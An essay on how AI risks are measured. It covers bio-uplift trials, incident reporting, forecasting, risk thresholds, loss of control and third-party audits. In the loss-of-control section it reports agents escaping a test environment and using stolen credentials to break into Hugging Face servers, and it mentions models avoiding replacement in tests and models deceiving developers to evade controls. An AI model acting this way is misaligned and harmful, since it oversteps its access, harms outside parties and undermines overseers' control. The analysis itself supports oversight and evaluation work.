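Some biosecurity writers object that this research focuses on the wrong people. They argue that experts will get dangerous help from a model long before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ran a biological weapons programme, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001. If governments wait for trials to show that novices can succeed, they may learn of the danger years late.

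The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill on a vast scale given the means, that makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. On these figures, an expert attacker would have to be more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice before experts posed the greater total risk. A ratio that large is quite possible for a task that almost no novice can complete, and the assumption that intent is equally common in both groups is a guess.

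The objection is therefore strong as an argument about timing. Expert uplift is likely to come before novice uplift, so a monitoring programme that ignores it loses an early warning. The reply is still right that novice uplift would be grave when it came, because it would add so many possible attackers.

There is some evidence that AI already helps experts produce better written plans. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 experts and 50 students plan parts of a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4. Those with the model scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among experts and 0.25 among students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, in which those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37. That difference was statistically significant,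 but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of expert uplift in a physical laboratory. Such a trial would be hard to run because experts are scarce and differ greatly in skill. Researchers could account for the differences in skill by having each expert do two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

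### Counts, surveys and trends

A trial can only measure what its designers thought to look for, so unanticipated harms appear first in records of ordinary use, such as company usage data, forum posts, surveys and complaints. The 2026 edition cites Dai and colleagues (2026), who studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the issue.

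Six months' warning is useful to a developer deciding whether to change a model. But a trend in posts cannot show how many users were becoming dependent, or whether ChatGPT caused it. The forum may have grown, attracted lonelier people, or become a place where it was easier to admit to such feelings. The researchers also knew which topic had later become news. Someone watching the forum at the time would have had to pick it out from many rising topics, most of which probably never became important.

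Counts have different weaknesses. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, estimates that photorealistic AI videos of such abuse rose by more than 26,000 per cent, or over 260-fold, between 2024 and 2025. The percentage does not show how common the material has become, because it would be the same for a rise from 10 videos to 2,610 as for a rise from 10,000 to 2.61 million. The number of videos that analysts find also depends on how hard they search and how many people send in reports. Extra searching might explain part of an increase this large, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

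UNICEF estimates, based on what children in 11 countries disclosed, that someone turned the images of 1.2 million children into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Because researchers know how many children they asked, a survey can show what share reported this, which a count alone cannot. It also includes victims whose images no analyst has found. It misses children who do not know that such an image exists or are ashamed to mention it. It also seldom reveals which tool the offender used, so a government that wants to act against particular apps would need another source for that information.

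Company usage data could supply some of the missing evidence, but the companies decide what to publish. The data also cover only users, so they can miss harm to people who don't use generative AI, such as a child depicted in a deepfake. The 2026 edition estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

### The problem of attribution

A precise measurement of a change may not show what caused it. For example, economists might find that the United States has a million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted, and that the decline began in the spring of 2023. Many people might blame AI, but the job figures alone might not show whether AI was the cause.

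Perhaps only 400,000 of the million would be an actual fall in employment. The rest would be growth that the old trend predicted but that did not happen, so the estimate would depend on whether that trend would have continued without AI. It could have ended for other reasons, since interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023 and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing would also make AI a less likely cause, at least at the start, because GPT-4 came out only in March 2023 and few employers could have reorganised their work around it so quickly.

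Researchers can narrow this down by comparing occupations that AI can largely do with similar ones that it cannot, or companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of AI. Early adopters, for example, may differ from late ones in other ways that affect hiring. The laboratory trial avoided this problem by assigning AI at random, but researchers cannot do that across a national economy.

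To measure effects on individual users, however, a developer could release a new feature to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how the feature affected emotional dependence, for example. The gradual widening of access that the Consensus borrows from drug trials would then provide evidence about causes as well as limit the harm from a bad release.

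### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are another kind of record, but existing systems collect only some of them. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on press coverage, so they would have missed the rise in emotional dependence until journalists wrote about it. Legal duties to report fall mainly on developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is hurt.

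Most near misses fall outside these rules, as do many failures that only a customer sees. At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot to collect reports of such incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that the world depends on frontier AI companies to learn how safe their models are, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it.

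Wong's model is aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Aviation has some advantages that AI lacks. Authorities know roughly how many flights take off, so they can calculate a rate from reports, whereas a rise in AI reports might reflect more failures, more use or more diligent reporting. A pilot usually knows when something has nearly gone wrong, but an office worker may never notice that an agent has mishandled a file. American pilots who promptly report their own mistakes also get some protection from penalties, and companies might want something similar before they report their mistakes to foreign governments. Even without a rate, a single well-described near miss can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had tested for.

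Better reporting has some political support. At a conference in Singapore earlier in October, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when attackers use AI (Ng, 2026, *Singapore International Cyber Week*). OECD head Mathias Cormann had already counted incident reporting among the most important safety infrastructure to build, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. But participation in Wong's pilot would be voluntary. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), the hosts promised further expert talks in their joint statement but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the proposal.

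## Forecasts, risk thresholds and independent audits

Trials and incident records cover only harms that have already begun or that researchers can imitate safely. For other harms, people must use judgement to extrapolate from the evidence, and they face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. According to the 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus*, waiting can make mitigation impossible. Forecasts, if they are good enough, offer a way to act before there is proof.

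### The record so far

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey about the laboratory biology trial. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists each predicted what share of novices would complete the trial's three core tasks.

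| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Knowing virology apparently did not help people predict how well novices would do, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The clearer finding is that the median forecaster in every group wrongly expected AI to help.

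The same people estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The estimates also moved closer together. That might reflect the new evidence, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which can produce agreement on its own. A 2028 without an outbreak would not show who was right, because that outcome is almost equally likely at 0.005 per cent and at 1 per cent.

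Forecasts of AI capabilities, by contrast, have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected models to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

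Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the scale. After a low score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, another doubling takes it to 8, though it is easy to expect 6.

These misses are not independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend would make nearly every forecast too low at once. They are strong evidence that forecasters were too cautious over the past 18 months, but weaker evidence that they will continue to be. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters also overestimated what people could do with models in this one biology trial. Anyone who had raised every estimate to correct for underestimating models' test performance would have done worse on that trial.

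### What a trend line leaves out

The simplest forecast extends a past trend. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which was above that trend. If the best score rises from there by 14 points a year, it will reach about 188 in November 2027.

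Extending the line predicts when a score will be reached, but it doesn't estimate harm. A model can raise its score by getting better at mathematics while remaining poor at choosing laboratory experiments. The index also leaves out a model's safeguards, who can use it, and how well its potential victims can defend themselves, all of which can change while the score stays the same.

AI systems can now make forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But a risk assessor mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how much the chance of an attack would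 rise if a company released a particular model. Nobody can score such a forecast if the company withholds the model, and Alexander counts conditional forecasts among the unsolved problems.

### Adding up a risk

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a large question into smaller ones. Nuclear engineers list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the safeguards that would have to fail. Suppose a plant loses power once in 10 years, the backup generators fail to start one time in 100, and operators then fail to restore power in time one time in 20. Multiplying these figures gives damage by this route about once in 20,000 years. The engineers repeat the calculation for every route they can think of and add the results.

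AI assessors have few records of how often their safeguards fail, while engineers have long records of this kind for generators. Safeguards can also fail together. If a company uses one model both to test a new system and to monitor it later, the same blind spot could cause both checks to fail. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would then make the system look far too safe.

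Such a calculation depends heavily on its inputs. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a novice causing a biological catastrophe without AI is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a government has set a threshold of 2 in 1,000. If AI changes the yearly risk in line with the laboratory trial's pooled estimate of uplift, it becomes 1.42 in 1,000, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The best estimate is below the threshold but the top of the range is above it, so we can't tell from the data whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it has is about one in seven. The release could go ahead if the threshold applied to the best estimate, but not if it required 95 per cent confidence that the model was below it. With the same central estimate, bringing the top of the range below 2 would require a trial roughly three and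 a half times as large, with more than 500 people.

Even that trial would leave several assumptions untested:

- The baseline is right. Starting from 1 in 2,000 puts the whole range below the threshold, and starting from 1 in 500 puts even the best estimate above it.
- Risk grows in proportion to success at a task. The forecasters in the Parry survey thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk of an outbreak. On the other hand, if an attack took five steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the total would rise almost sixfold.
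- The number of attempts stays the same. AI might encourage people to try who would otherwise never have started.
- The trial resembles the threat. A real attacker might have a better model than the participants had, more patience, or safeguards to get past.
- Novices are the only people whom AI helps. A sum that leaves out experts could miss the larger part of the risk.

Because so much depends on assumptions, developers need to state them openly so that others can challenge them. In a safety case, a developer makes a claim, such as that a model is safe to release with certain safeguards, and supports it with arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions. The easiest argument is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. But several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, according to the second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio,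 Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Those developers have to argue instead that their safeguards would work, which is harder to prove.

Safety cases have a mixed history. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake, so a safety case needs a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in it.

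### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In practice, AI developers mostly define risk thresholds by capability rather than numerically. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

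A capability threshold is easier to apply than a yearly probability, but it does not specify the size of the risk. Two companies could use the same threshold and accept very different chances of disaster, depending on their safeguards and number of users.

A threshold also has little force if the company that set it can change what happens when a model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after their models crossed earlier thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The argument for dropping them is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. The argument against is that a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to abandon it. Both arguments support a rule that binds all competitors at once.

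Researchers can estimate a risk, but deciding whether to accept it is a choice about who bears it and who benefits. In other industries, public bodies often make that choice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public.

AI law has no equivalent figure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign the Act's accompanying code of practice set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but also lets them choose the thresholds.

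The American federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, but companies that police one another also share an interest in setting thresholds that none of them will reach soon.

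### The hardest case: loss of control

Nobody has a baseline for loss of control, because it has never happened. Bengio and colleagues describe assessing it as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The scenarios also differ widely, since they may involve one system or many and begin by accident or by intent.

Researchers can still test for precursor capabilities, such as whether an agent can copy itself to another machine, resist being shut down, or improve the software around it. The results give early evidence about separate abilities, but they are difficult to combine into an estimate of overall risk. For example, an agent might succeed at each of four necessary steps half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all four in about 6 per cent of attempts. If success at all four depends on the same underlying skill, the figure could be close to 50 per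 cent.

Propensity is even harder to estimate. In some tests, models have used their limited abilities to avoid being replaced, but testers often design these scenarios to provoke that behaviour, and models may recognise them as tests. How often models behave this way in tests is therefore a poor guide to how often they will do so in use.

Some evidence now comes from outside planned tests. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The incident fell short of loss of control as the Consensus defines it, but it shows that agents can break out of containment while pursuing an ordinary goal.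 An assessor therefore doesn't need to assume that a model seeks power to take the possibility of escape seriously.

People might also give up control deliberately. Some users already run agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. Testing a model's tendency to escape would not reveal this risk, because it comes from a person's decision to give up control.

People could also lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI. Each step might be sensible on its own, and no test of a single model would detect the trend. An assessor could track how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations, but a falling rate could mean that the advice has improved or that the officials have lost the ability to judge it.

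### What an auditor can establish

A developer that assesses its own model stands to lose money if the result is unfavourable. Third-party audits are meant to correct for this, but how much an auditor can conclude depends on how much access the auditor has. Charnock and colleagues (2026), cited in the second edition, distinguish three levels of access.

With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, which can reveal a dangerous capability but not rule one out. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and more information about how the developer built it, so the auditor can try harder to bring out its capabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can examine and modify the model's internals, for example to look for signs that the model recognises a test or to check whether a little further training restores an ability it seemed to lack.

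Even with full access to a model, an auditor needs internal documents, records of how staff use the model, and conversations with employees to establish whether the developer follows its own safety procedures.

In an audit with deep access, the developer fears theft of a very valuable model, and the auditor fears that a developer who sees the tests will train the model to pass them. The Consensus therefore proposes a double-blind design. The two parties would place the model and the tests in a secure computing environment that neither can inspect freely and that would release only agreed results. Bengio and colleagues consider such infrastructure possible, but much of the engineering remains to be done. The auditor would also need proof that the model in the secure environment is the one that customers use.

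Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A common scale would stop a company from presenting a week of black-box testing as equal to a long investigation. Credentials for auditors would help customers tell competent firms from lenient ones, which is hard to do now. Neither measure would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

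The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Their dates for control standards fall the following January, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to audit against.

OpenAI has already begun a trial of deeper access. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing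 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception. This review is especially useful because safety benchmarks agree poorly with one another.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to begin.

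### Whether a company acts on what it finds

The Consensus includes system safety because an accurate assessment reduces risk only if someone acts on it. When staff discover that a model behaves dangerously, managers may escalate the problem or play it down to protect a release date. An assessor can ask who has the authority to stop a release, whether a warning can reach the board, and how the last person to give one was treated. Bengio and colleagues report that such audits are uncommon in AI.

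A dispute at OpenAI shows why independent audits would be difficult. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

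Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. She said she had asked for the access to be removed and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

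The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, and the former employees have an interest in their own version. A company can have good reasons to punish employees who mishandle secrets, even if they do valuable safety work. But if employees cannot tell which conversations with an auditor could get them fired, they will probably say less, and the audit will be less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is right.

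They also feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened. METR is one of the four assessors in the November pilot. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover discussions with employees, so the assessors will be among the first to learn how freely those employees are willing to talk.
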